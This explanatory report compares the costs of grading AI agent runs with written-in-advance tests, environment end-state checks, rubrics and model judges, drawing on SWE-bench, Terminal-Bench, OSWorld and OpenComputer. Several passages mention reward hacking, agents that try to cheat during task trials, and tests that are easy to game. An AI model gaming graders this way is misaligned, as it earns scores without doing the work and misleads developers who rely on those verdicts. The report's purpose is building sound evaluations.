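# Paying for the grading of AI agents up front: tests, environment checks and reusable rubrics against judging each run

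## What grading an agent run costs and when the cost is paid

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands or filling in forms. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Judging whether the work succeeded costs money. A developer can pay for a person or another model to judge each attempt, or spend the money earlier, while building the task, on a test, a checking program or a list of criteria that can be reused for every attempt.

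A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first action to final output. People who train models also call it a rollout. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and their results during a run. A grader is the program, model or person that assigns the verdict or score. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, has nearly the same definitions but calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". It also separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

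### One bug and four graders

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) examined how fifteen coding agents handled a request to fix a bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's form element for entering dates crashed with an overflow error when the year was too large for the computer's native integers. The element already had a few lines that caught other invalid dates and returned their parts as plain text. Thirteen agents extended those lines to catch the overflow too.

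A human reviewer could grade such a fix by reading the changed lines and perhaps testing the code with an absurd year. This takes no preparation, but the reviewer has to put in the same effort for the next fix.

A model judge is a language model that grades an agent's run. In the simplest setup, it receives the bug report and the changed lines in a single call and returns a verdict. This costs far less than having a programmer grade the run, but Gerek and colleagues point out that a judge given only those two texts cannot look at the rest of the code.

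A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task, often weighted, against which a person or model marks each run. Gerek and colleagues had an agent explore Django's code from before the fix and write nine criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. One criterion with weight 3 required that an oversized year no longer trigger the error, and one with weight 1 required that the fix not weaken existing tests. A model judge then marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the score was the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. Nine of the thirteen similar fixes scored 1.0. The other four, which had also edited other files, scored 0.909.

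The last grader is a test, a short program that submits an oversized year and compares the result with an expected value. Django's developers had fixed the bug by returning the text "0-0-0", and their test accepts only that value, which the bug report had not mentioned. All thirteen fixes return the oversized date as text instead, so they all fail. Tests are one kind of executable check, a program that gives a verdict without human or model judgement. Another kind is the end-state check, which inspects the files, database or application that the agent leaves behind.

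Gerek and colleagues class this as a test that enforces an unstated requirement. It produces a false fail, which is this report's term for a verdict that rejects good work; a false pass is one that accepts bad work. The rubric had the same fault. Two of its criteria, worth 5 of the 22 points, described the plain-text fallback that most agents chose, so the developers' own fix scored only 0.773.

### Up-front cost, per-run cost and upkeep

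The four graders differ in when the money leaves the budget. Up-front cost, F, is what a developer spends once per task, before grading any run, on building and validating the grader. Per-run cost, v, is the expense of grading one run. Upkeep, M, covers later spending on a grader already in use: audits, repairs, defences against gaming, replacement. For n runs of one task the total is

C(n) = F + v·n + M

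Gerek and colleagues found that writing one of their rubrics cost a median of $0.25 and judging one fix against it cost about half a cent. They state the cost of grading N candidates as one rubric generation plus N judgments. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), from which they took the method, also separates a fixed cost per task from a grading cost that grows with the number of runs.

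The cost of grading a run depends heavily on how much the grader reads. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), a study of how to select coding trajectories for training, estimates the cost of having a model judge read 38,382 whole trajectories at about $2,750, or roughly 7 cents each. The judge had about 28,000 tokens (word fragments) to read per run. Gerek and colleagues paid half a cent per run, at the same price per input token, for a judge that saw the bug report, the changed lines and the criteria.

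Suppose grader 1 costs more to build than grader 2 but less to use, and upkeep is equal. Setting F1 + v1·n equal to F2 + v2·n and solving for n gives the break-even point, the number of graded runs at which the grader with the higher up-front cost becomes cheaper in total:

n* = (F1 − F2) / (v2 − v1)

The figures in the following table are invented, and upkeep is zero.

| Grader (invented figures) | F | v | Total, 10 runs | Total, 100 runs | Total, 10,000 runs |
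|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $0 | $25.00 | $250 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| Model judge | $10 | $0.20 | $12 | $30 | $2,010 |
| Test | $400 | $0.10 | $401 | $410 | $1,400 |

The test breaks even with the reviewer after 400 / 24.90, or about 16 runs, and with the model judge after 390 / 0.10, or 3,900 runs. A claim that tests "pay for themselves" therefore means little unless it specifies what they replace. The second figure is also sensitive to price changes because its denominator is a small difference between two small prices. If the judge's price falls from 20 cents to 15, the break-even point doubles to 7,800 runs, and at 10 cents the test never breaks even. Any difference in upkeep changes the numerator, so a single $200 repair to the test raises the original break-even point from 3,900 runs to 5,900.

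In these formulas, n counts runs of the same task, so a thousand runs spread over a thousand tasks need a thousand tests. But many tasks can sometimes share part of the up-front cost. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that one simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often supports just one.

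### The cost of a wrong verdict

A grader can be cheap to run and still expensive to rely on. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), which concerns choosing among several graders for each answer, keeps the price of running a grader apart from its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The total cost likewise needs a separate term, W, for the losses that follow from wrong verdicts:

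W = n · (p·Lp + q·Lq)

p is the share of graded runs that end in a false pass, and Lp is the loss from each one; q and Lq are the same quantities for false fails. Since W grows with n, it acts like an addition to the per-run cost. More runs reduce F per run but not W per run, so a test that saves ten cents a run but adds twenty cents of expected loss per run never breaks even.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software around a model, uses scenarios that assign a value to each verified success and a loss to each false pass, then solves for the loss at which a more expensive set-up becomes worthwhile. In the invented figures, the reviewer costs $24.90 more per run than a test that already exists. If the reviewer would prevent one false pass in every fifty runs, it is worth the extra money once a false pass costs more than $1,245. A mistaken refund might cost less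 than that, and a security hole might cost much more.

According to *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a false pass can reinforce bad work in training and inflates the scores of weak systems in a benchmark. A false fail can slow learning or depress scores, but it does not reward failure. The study inferred these effects rather than measuring them. A fixed test repeats its mistake on every run that takes the same route, as the thirteen Django fixes show, whereas a tired reviewer may misjudge one fix and get the next one right.

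### Wei's argument for work done beforehand

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave a general reason why spending at the start should lower the cost of each later verdict. Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, which he calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is close to symmetric, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to establish whether it benefits a general population.

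Wei also claims that people can improve the asymmetry by "front-loading some research about the task". He gives three examples. Checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key at hand. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but test cases with ample coverage make the check quick, and the programming-exercise site LeetCode uses them for this. The third task is to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones would let a checker accept any name on it at once, but in many cases checking would still take work, because a name missing from the list may belong to a lesser-known player whom somebody has to look up.

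In the cost formula, work done beforehand raises F and lowers v. The answer key brings v almost to zero. The list of footballers lowers the average v, but some cases still need individual judgement. The programming example depends on "ample coverage", because a test suite with gaps is just as fast but wrong more often, which moves the expense from v to W. Wei argues from examples and doesn't estimate what the preparation costs, so his essay explains how front-loading can work but not when it is worth the money.

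Wei's "verifier's law" explains why someone might put a great deal of work into an answer key or test suite. It holds that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to the ease of checking solutions to it. Wei breaks verifiability into five parts: people agree on what counts as a good solution, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict correlates closely with quality, and scores rank solutions by degree. An answer key or test suite mostly helps with checking solutions quickly and in large numbers, and it can't settle what counts as a good solution when people disagree.

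### Who pays for grading

Benchmark builders pay the up-front cost F so that others can compare systems on equal terms. SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues that includes the Django bug, comes with tests for this purpose, and PaperBench, a benchmark of attempts to replicate research papers, comes with rubrics. Everyone who later uses these benchmarks pays only the low cost v for each run they grade.

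AI laboratories pay for grading because their training depends on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the strategies behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A faulty grader can lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. They put the usual price of a task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

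For these buyers n can be large. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task in each training run and five uses of the task over its life, which makes 320 graded runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that laboratories should spend more on each. Tasks that laboratories keep for measuring progress may be used even more. In the recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Niederman, Yang and Erdil of Mechanize describe laboratories that score hundreds of unreleased versions of a model and repeat the same task dozens of times to reduce noise. That would mean thousands of graded runs for one task.

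Agents that firms deploy for customers or employees meet new requests all day, so a grader built for one request may never be used again. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of how practitioners check deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered, 74% used human checking, 52% a model judge and 42% rule-based checks, with several answers allowed. Fifteen of the 20 teams in its case studies had no benchmark set of their own. The survey sample is small, but the interviews suggest a reason for these results, which is that most of the agents work without fast automatic signals of success. Coding is a rare exception, because programs can be compiled and tests run. For one team's insurance agent, feedback comes as financial losses or delays in patient approvals. *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells agent-building tools, found similar shares, with 59.8%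 using human review and 53.3% using model judges.

Firms that pay for grading run by run can have people review only some of the runs. Some teams in the case studies have a model judge rate its confidence in each response, send the doubtful ones to experts, and sample the rest at random. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper design in which one model call per trajectory produces both the scores and a diagnosis of what went wrong. Firms can also pay part of the cost up front. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and to reuse them whenever the agent changes. It warns that such suites take more investment at the start and need continuing maintenance.

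Some people want to spend the grading budget on executable tests and end-state checks, because a program can grade the ten-thousandth run as cheaply as the first and by the same standard. Others would spend it on reusable rubrics, because a model can apply written criteria to work that no program can fully check. Still others prefer to judge each run as it comes, because a grader who sees the actual work can recognise good solutions and failures that nobody foresaw when building the task.

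## The case for tests written in advance

Once a test is written, a program can check an agent's work with it, usually within minutes, without a person having to read the work. Anthropic says code-based graders are fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug.

Reproducibility matters most when a developer compares two agents, or two versions of the same one. If the same test grades both, a gap between their scores can't come from a stricter reviewer or a reworded instruction to a model judge. The gap can still come from chance, because an agent that succeeds on one run may fail on the next, but cheap grading makes it easier to repeat the runs. A failed test is also easy to investigate because it typically reports the input, the expected value and the value it received, which helps a developer see whether the agent or the test was wrong.

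In Anthropic's view, writing tests early also forces engineers to settle disagreements about unusual cases, which can arise even when they have read the same specification. When a new model comes out, a team with a test suite can evaluate it and upgrade in days instead of facing weeks of testing.

Some benchmark builders go further and almost entirely exclude other graders. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Its rules allow a model judge only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* by Bercovich (2026), one of the benchmark's contributors and reviewers. The task's author must show that the judge essentially never errs, for example by showing that several different models always agree when they grade the same work.

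### How SWE-bench grades a run

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of twelve open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits changed code in a pull request, often with tests that check the change, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Each merged pull request that resolves an issue and includes tests can become a task in the benchmark.

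1. The benchmark restores the repository, meaning the project's whole collection of files, to its state just before the developer's fix.
2. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue. The builders left out comments posted after the developer began the fix, since these might give away the solution.
3. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests. Its changes become a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed.
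4. A grading program applies the patch inside a container, a packaged environment with the versions of Python and other software that the project needed at the time.
5. The program runs the hidden tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent has solved the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent has broken something that used to work.
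6. The run succeeds if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit.

The average task has about 9 fail-to-pass tests and 121 tests in all. The tests come from the test files that the developer's pull request edited, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good one. SymPy's function kernS turns typed text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", because it used a variable named kern before giving it a value. The developers' fix came with this check:

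`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

In the frozen repository, the call crashes before Python can compare anything, so the test fails. One agent might repair the function by giving the variable a value earlier, and another by rewriting the code so it doesn't need the variable. Both pass if the function returns the right expression and the other tests still succeed. An agent that only suppresses the error and returns nothing fails. No one has to read any of the three patches to grade them. But the test uses only one input, so a patch that handled only that exact text would also pass.

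### What the maintainers had already paid for

SymPy's developers wrote that line to protect their own project. SWE-bench reused thousands of such tests for free, along with the programmers' knowledge of how each project should behave. This removed most of the test writing from F, the up-front cost in the formula. SWE-bench's builders still had to find suitable pull requests, construct the environments and confirm that each test worked.

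Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests. They selected merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file, then ran the tests before and after each developer's fix. They kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, since an agent could hardly guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

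Programs did most of that filtering, but people had to build the environments. They built one for each release of a project. A separate environment for each task would have been the most reliable option but also the most work, and a single one for the whole project would not have worked for older versions of the code. For each release, they read the documentation to find the right Python version, supporting packages and installation command. Many tasks could then use the same environment. Epoch AI, which later repackaged the containers, counted 850 Django tasks that rely on 12 environments.

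Graders can reuse a project's tests only if its developers wrote some. For a separate training set, Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement that a pull request include test changes, which let them collect 19,000 examples from 37 other projects. They trained their model to reproduce the developers' fixes, so they didn't need to grade its attempts.

### The screening campaign of 2024

Project maintainers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check one particular fix, and agents often produce a different one. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work autonomously, and found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. Some tests were too specific, and some issue descriptions were too vague. In other cases the environment was so difficult to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did.

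An issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows the first two faults together. A user noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they settled on in a discussion that the agent never sees. An agent that made the setting work as described would fail the test.

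OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to look for such faults. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 samples, and candidates had to pass a test based on them. The developers then screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and three people labelled each one. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 on either question meant the task should be removed. They also estimated how long the fix would take a developer, and could report other problems, such as a test that was easy to game.

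OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings, so one annotator's objection was enough to remove a task. The annotators flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct work. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left roughly 540. From these it built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, including as many tasks as it could that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. It acknowledged that the filter had probably removed some sound tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in those that remained.

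With the best available agent software, GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the gain did not come simply from choosing easier tasks.

Labeling each of 1,699 tasks three times took 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every task kept. OpenAI's account gives no hours, but assuming 20 minutes per review, the work took about 1,700 hours, or 3.4 hours per task kept. A benchmark can thus reuse existing tests and still need many hours of review to find out which ones are usable. Even after this review, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page describing its own use of it.

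The money did buy something many others could use. The SWE-bench leaderboard applies the same 500 tasks to simple agents, systems that retrieve relevant files first, and systems that make several attempts and review them, so the teams that submit results don't have to hire annotators again.

### Machine time and storage

To grade the full set, a team needs 500 working containers, which it can download or spend hours building from source. LogicStar, which has published a faster way of distributing them, puts the standard download at more than 100 GiB, which expands to 240 GiB on disk. Epoch AI measured the original containers at 189 GiB, counting shared parts only once, and reduced this to 30 GiB. For example, most of one Django container's own layer was a complete copy of the project's version history. Moving that copy into a part that many containers share cut the layer from 330 MB to 40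 MB.

With the containers ready, Epoch AI ran all 500 tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on a single machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. That time includes both the agents' work and the tests. An hour on 32 cores is about four core-minutes per task, which would cost a third of a cent at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, excluding the fees for the agent's model.

Epoch AI made those measurements with models from early 2025 and a limit of 300,000 tokens per task. It now allows 2 million tokens, plus 20 million more that the model rereads from a cache, so a full evaluation can take much longer. The agent uses that extra time, while the tests take about as long as before because their running time depends on the project and hardly on how long the agent worked.

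By these figures, a test costs about as much as a cheap model judge, such as the one that cost Gerek and colleagues half a cent per fix. The better argument for tests over such a judge is that they give the same fix the same verdict every time, though only in a stable environment. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Some of those 16 have tests that need network access, and some use old versions of projects that conflict with the packages specified for them.

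### Tests commissioned for new tasks

Much of the work people want from agents has no merged pull request to build a task from. Somebody then has to invent the task, build its environment, write a reference solution to prove the task is possible, and write the tests. Terminal-Bench gets its tasks this way. Its call for contributions to version 3.0 asked for tests that a solution passes "if and only if it correctly completes the task", so the tests must neither pass an incorrect solution nor fail a correct one.

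In Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark factory*, a recorded interview, Terminal-Bench's co-creator Alex Shaw calls verification "often the hardest part of task creation". Records of working agents can supply instructions, and perhaps environments, but not a checker. Shaw and his colleague Mike Merrill wrote the first tasks themselves and ran short of ideas after about ten each. They then turned to outside contributors, the best of whom could recreate difficult problems from their own careers.

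A task that Bercovich designed shows how much work the tests alone can take. The agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it running at the login screen. Bercovich found it hard to tell whether an installation had worked, so he required a remote display that he could watch. His test searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of twelve Windows files. It also takes a screenshot, which must match reference pictures of the login screen by at least 85%. To confirm that the agent created the right user account, the test checks for a picture file that exists only if certain set-up scripts ran. Installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the task was left out of the official set because it was too slow and awkward to run, so the benchmark never used the tests Bercovich had built.

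Bercovich's main rule is that tests should check outcomes and leave the method to the agent. One task he reviewed asked for file permissions that let only certain people perform each operation. Some of its tests tried the operations as different users. Others inspected the permission settings, and these might have rejected an unusual arrangement that worked. Outcomes are harder to test when they vary between runs. In another of his tasks, the agent trains word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. "Queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king", but over 25 runs "king" ranked anywhere from first to fortieth among the nearest words. Any cut-off within that range would have failed some sound runs, and he was never satisfied with the test.

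Reviewing tasks adds to the up-front work. Terminal-Bench's team credits more than 100 contributors and reviewers for the 74 tasks in the first release of version 3.0. Reviewers assess a proposal before the author builds it. The finished task then goes through automatic checks, a model judge, trial runs and a senior reviewer. In the trials, the team runs the reference solution, strong agents, and agents that try to cheat. Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and reading the failures to find out whether the task is hard or just unfair. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark in the same style, limits human review by running automatic checks every time an author changes a task. Reviewers see only the tasks that pass.

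The announcement of version 3.0 gives the number of people and tasks but not the hours worked. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web-search tasks, reports at least 1,000 hours of work on 130 tasks, including collecting them, or nearly 8 hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $770 per task, within the price range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. The figure is only a rough guide to the cost of Terminal-Bench tasks, because Mind2Web 2's graders are scripts that guide a model judge through a tree of criteria.

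Spending on tests continues after release. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 that May, and fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 in version 4.0. Moving tests to another team's machines can also cause problems. When *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically written graders, ran version 4.0 in its own environment, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more.

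Correcting a test written in advance does not always require running the agents again. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files an agent produces and tested them in a separate container. If a test turns out to be too strict, the team can repair it and regrade the saved files. The agents have to run again only if the instructions, environment or resources change.

### Existing programs as the source of correct outputs

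When an agent's task is to reproduce an existing program, the original program's output can provide the correct answers for the tests. *ProgramBench* (2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, without the source code, and requires it to write a new program that behaves the same way. To write the tests, the benchmark's builders had another agent explore the original and generate commands for it. Each test compares the new program's output with the original's. Some of the generated tests checked nothing or were trivially true, so the builders flagged them and had the test-writing agent revise them.

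This makes large test suites possible. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports 248,853 tests for its 200 tasks, with a median of 770 per task. On average, a task's tests run 79.7% of the original program's lines. The arrangement also reduces the problem of unstated requirements, which the agents that fixed Django's date bug failed to meet. An agent in ProgramBench can run the original program with the same command as the test and see the output.

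Someone still has to choose which behaviour to compare. *Building to the Test* (2026) uses 222 such tests to grade agents that rebuild a library of user-interface components, the kind a website might use for buttons and menus. A component does nothing visible until an application displays it, so the tests run on a demonstration application built with the library. They can find a fault in the library only if it affects how that application behaves.

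The choice of inputs also limits what a test can show. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) tests models that try to recover readable source code from compiled programs. The benchmark runs the original and recovered versions on a fixed set of inputs and compares the results. The inputs come from a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates inputs to reach different parts of a program. Any difference in the results proves that the two versions are not equivalent, but versions that match on all of these inputs may still differ on others. The share of matching programs is therefore an upper limit on the share that is equivalent.

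This kind of grader counts the original program's mistakes as correct answers. It also needs an original, so it works for rebuilding or translating software but not for a feature that no program has yet.

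## The case for checking the end state of a built environment

Much of the work people give to agents produces no code to test. An agent that changes a customer's order or files an expense claim works in existing software, and an end-state check grades the agent by the state it leaves that software in.

The check needs a known starting point. Before each run, a set-up program loads a seeded state of customers, orders, messages and files whose values the task's author chose. The agent then works until it stops or runs out of steps, and the grading program compares the final state with what the task required. Since every run starts from the same data, the author can work out the correct final values once and reuse them.

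*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 369 tasks on a desktop computer. Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark can reset to a saved condition. After the run, a "getter" function fetches the relevant part of the state and an "evaluator" function compares it with the target. For example, if the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser, the getter fetches the cookie data and the evaluator checks that none of Amazon's remain, whichever menu the agent used. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because a user had asked for a feature that doesn't exist, and an agent passes these only by declaring them infeasible.

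### A checker for a changed order

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the mug in order 1042 from blue to green and leave the rest of the order alone. The shop's software adjusts its stock figures whenever an order changes. This invented checker compares a copy of the database from before the run with one from afterwards:

```
function check(before, after):

    # Did the agent make the requested change?
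    if order 1042 is missing from after:
        return FAIL, "order 1042 is gone"
    if after.orders[1042].item != "green mug":
        return FAIL, "order 1042 has the wrong item"

    # Work out what the whole database should now contain.
    expected = copy of before
    expected.orders[1042].item = "green mug"
    expected.stock["blue mug"]  += 1
    expected.stock["green mug"] -= 1

    # Did anything else change?
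    ignored = [orders[1042].last_modified, access_log]
    for each field in expected or after, except those in ignored:
        if after[field] != expected[field]:
            return FAIL, "unexpected value in " + field

    return PASS
```

Without the final loop, an agent could fix order 1042, cancel order 1043 by mistake and still pass. But the loop works only if the author has thought of every legitimate side effect. If the author forgets to allow for changes to the stock figures, every correct run fails. The modification time and access log differ from run to run, so the checker has to ignore them and will miss any real damage to them.

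Whoever writes the checker also has to decide which solutions to accept. An agent might cancel order 1042 and place a new order for a green mug. The customer would get the right mug, but this checker would fail the run. That would be a false fail unless the customer needed to keep the original order.

### Environment and checker as separate costs

Several tasks can use the same shop, but each usually needs its own checker. If the environment costs E to build, k tasks share it and each checker costs c, the up-front cost per task is

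F = E/k + c

In a hypothetical example, an environment costs $20,000 and each task needs a $300 checker, so a single task costs $20,300. The cost per task falls to $2,300 with ten tasks, $500 with a hundred and $320 with a thousand. It can't fall below $300 because every task needs its own checker, and at a thousand tasks the checkers account for 94% of the total cost.

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on OSWorld's 369 tasks, or 4.9 hours per task. The 268 tasks that each used a single application took 650 hours, about 2.4 each. The 101 tasks that spanned several applications took 750 hours, about 7.4 each, and double-checking took the remaining 400 hours. The breakdown lists no hours for building the underlying platform. Xie and colleagues estimate that preparing a starting state took about one hour per task, while writing and examining its checker took two. They wrote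 134 different evaluation functions, so each function served fewer than three tasks on average.

Spending two hours on each checker did not prevent false fails. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 57 runs that had failed on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of OSWorld. In eight of them, the agent had found a valid solution that the checker rejected, and in two more the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that reports no battery. The same audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs on WorkArena, whose checkers read records in the business software ServiceNow. However, a true error rate as high as 12% could produce that result by chance. A database record can take fewer acceptable forms than a finished document, which may explain part of the difference. The audit covered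 only failed runs, so it did not measure false passes.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by matching receipts in an inbox with bank charges, finding employee details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives during the task. Real websites change their layouts and block automated visitors, so the builders made their own versions of 31 sites, including email, banking and team chat. Building these sites increases E, but several tasks can share an inbox or bank.

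The checkers have also grown, to an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The agent gets partial credit for each checkpoint that the final state satisfies, regardless of the order it reached them in. Programs decide most checkpoints. A model judge uses a checklist of yes-or-no items for questions such as whether an email suits its context. Its answers contribute 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of any task's score. Before using a judge prompt, the builders tested it on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones.

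Validation accounts for much of the time and money spent on such long tasks. A coding agent first writes tests for the scoring rules. Two people then complete the task independently, and several strong agents attempt it, sometimes finding solutions the author didn't expect. At the median of 1.6 hours each, the two human attempts take 3.2 hours, about two-thirds of the total labor that went into an average OSWorld task. The agents' attempts are expensive too. In the benchmark's main evaluation, GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task, so one pass through all 108 tasks at those settings would cost about $2,750.

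Other teams can then reuse the work. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) built its Windows tasks on the original OSWorld framework. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a study of software that helps agents with long tasks, took its tasks, virtual machine, mock websites and scoring procedure from OSWorld 2.0. But for the parts of the grading that need a model judge, it used Qwen 3.7-Plus, the same model as its agent, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* had used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

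### How OpenComputer builds its verifiers

People wrote the checkers for OSWorld. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, had a coding agent write them instead, for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. (This is Jinbiao Wei, not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.)

The agent first builds a verifier for each application, a Python program with an average of 17.7 commands for inspecting or checking the application's state. To do this, the agent lists what can be inspected, such as document contents, preferences, bookmarks and metadata, and looks for the most reliable way to read each item, which may be through a browser's debugging connection or a spreadsheet's saved file. It then tests the commands on the running application, using examples that should pass and others that should fail, and fixes any commands that don't work.

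These tests can miss errors that appear only in real use, so the verifier goes through a second round of repairs:

1. A strong agent carries out about 15 easy or medium tasks in the application, and the system saves the final state of each run.
2. A model evaluator examines the run and decides whether each criterion was met. The verifier separately does the same from the saved state.
3. The system looks at each disagreement and decides whether the verifier was at fault.
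4. If so, it revises the verifier's code or documentation and tries again on the same saved state. The task and its expected outcome stay fixed.

In one of these tasks, an agent had to import three images into darktable, a photo program, then tag and rate them. The agent succeeded, but the verifier marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it searched for the tags in the wrong database file. Redirecting the search fixed all four. In an experiment with 450 such runs, the two graders disagreed on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to the verifier and repaired 68 of them within three attempts.

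The system writes the benchmark tasks only after this. A model proposes realistic goals without starting from the available commands, so that it doesn't just pick goals that are easy to check. If no command covers a goal, the coding agent adds one where it can. The finished tasks average 6.9 checks each, or about 6,900 in total. These checks use 584 commands, roughly 12 checks per command, so the tasks share much of their checking code. Wei and colleagues don't report the cost of construction, so we can't calculate the saving in dollars.

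The checks also work for agents that use the software in different ways. On 343 tasks that could be done either through the screen or through the command line, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% through the screen and 67.2% through the command line. Wei and colleagues could compare these rates directly because both methods had to reach the same final state.

### What the 120-run comparison shows

Wei and colleagues then compared their verifiers with a model judge. They sampled 120 tasks and had human annotators and both graders judge the completed runs, with both graders using the same checklist. The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the verifier and 92.2% for the model judge. But a task succeeds only if every item passes, so one wrong mark can reverse the verdict.

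The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. In one example, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into the first. The result looks nearly correct on screen, especially when the grid lines are faint or the image has been shrunk. A program that opens the workbook can read what each cell contains.

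Other evidence may never appear in a screenshot. A spreadsheet shows a number but can hide the formula behind it, and a collapsed panel can hide a wrong setting. In a terminal, an error message may have scrolled out of view, or the agent may have failed to create a required file. A program can look these up, while the judge has to guess them from partial evidence.

The 18-run difference is too large to be due to chance. If the 120 runs are a fair sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 88% to 97% for the verifier and 71% to 85% for the judge. But the comparison covers only OpenComputer's own tasks, all of which had to be fully checkable by a program. OpenComputer excluded 17 generated tasks that were not. For instance, a program may find the boxes and the arrow in a diagram but be unable to tell whether the arrow connects the boxes as intended.

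The judge also had less information, because it worked from screenshots and couldn't open the workbook. A model that could open it might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against judging from screenshots than against model judges in general. The verifiers had also been repaired before the comparison. Before the repairs, they agreed with the human annotators on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, or about 102 runs. They therefore already led the judge by seven runs, and the repairs added the other eleven. A model evaluator helped find the errors to repair, so part of the verifiers' accuracy comes from model judging done in advance.

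The published totals don't separate false passes from false fails, and anyone estimating the harm from wrong verdicts would need that breakdown. The shared checklist is another weakness, because if it omits a requirement, both graders can accept bad work and still agree with a human who marks the same items. A team with no stake in OpenComputer could check for such omissions by writing new tasks and having people judge the results from the original instructions alone.

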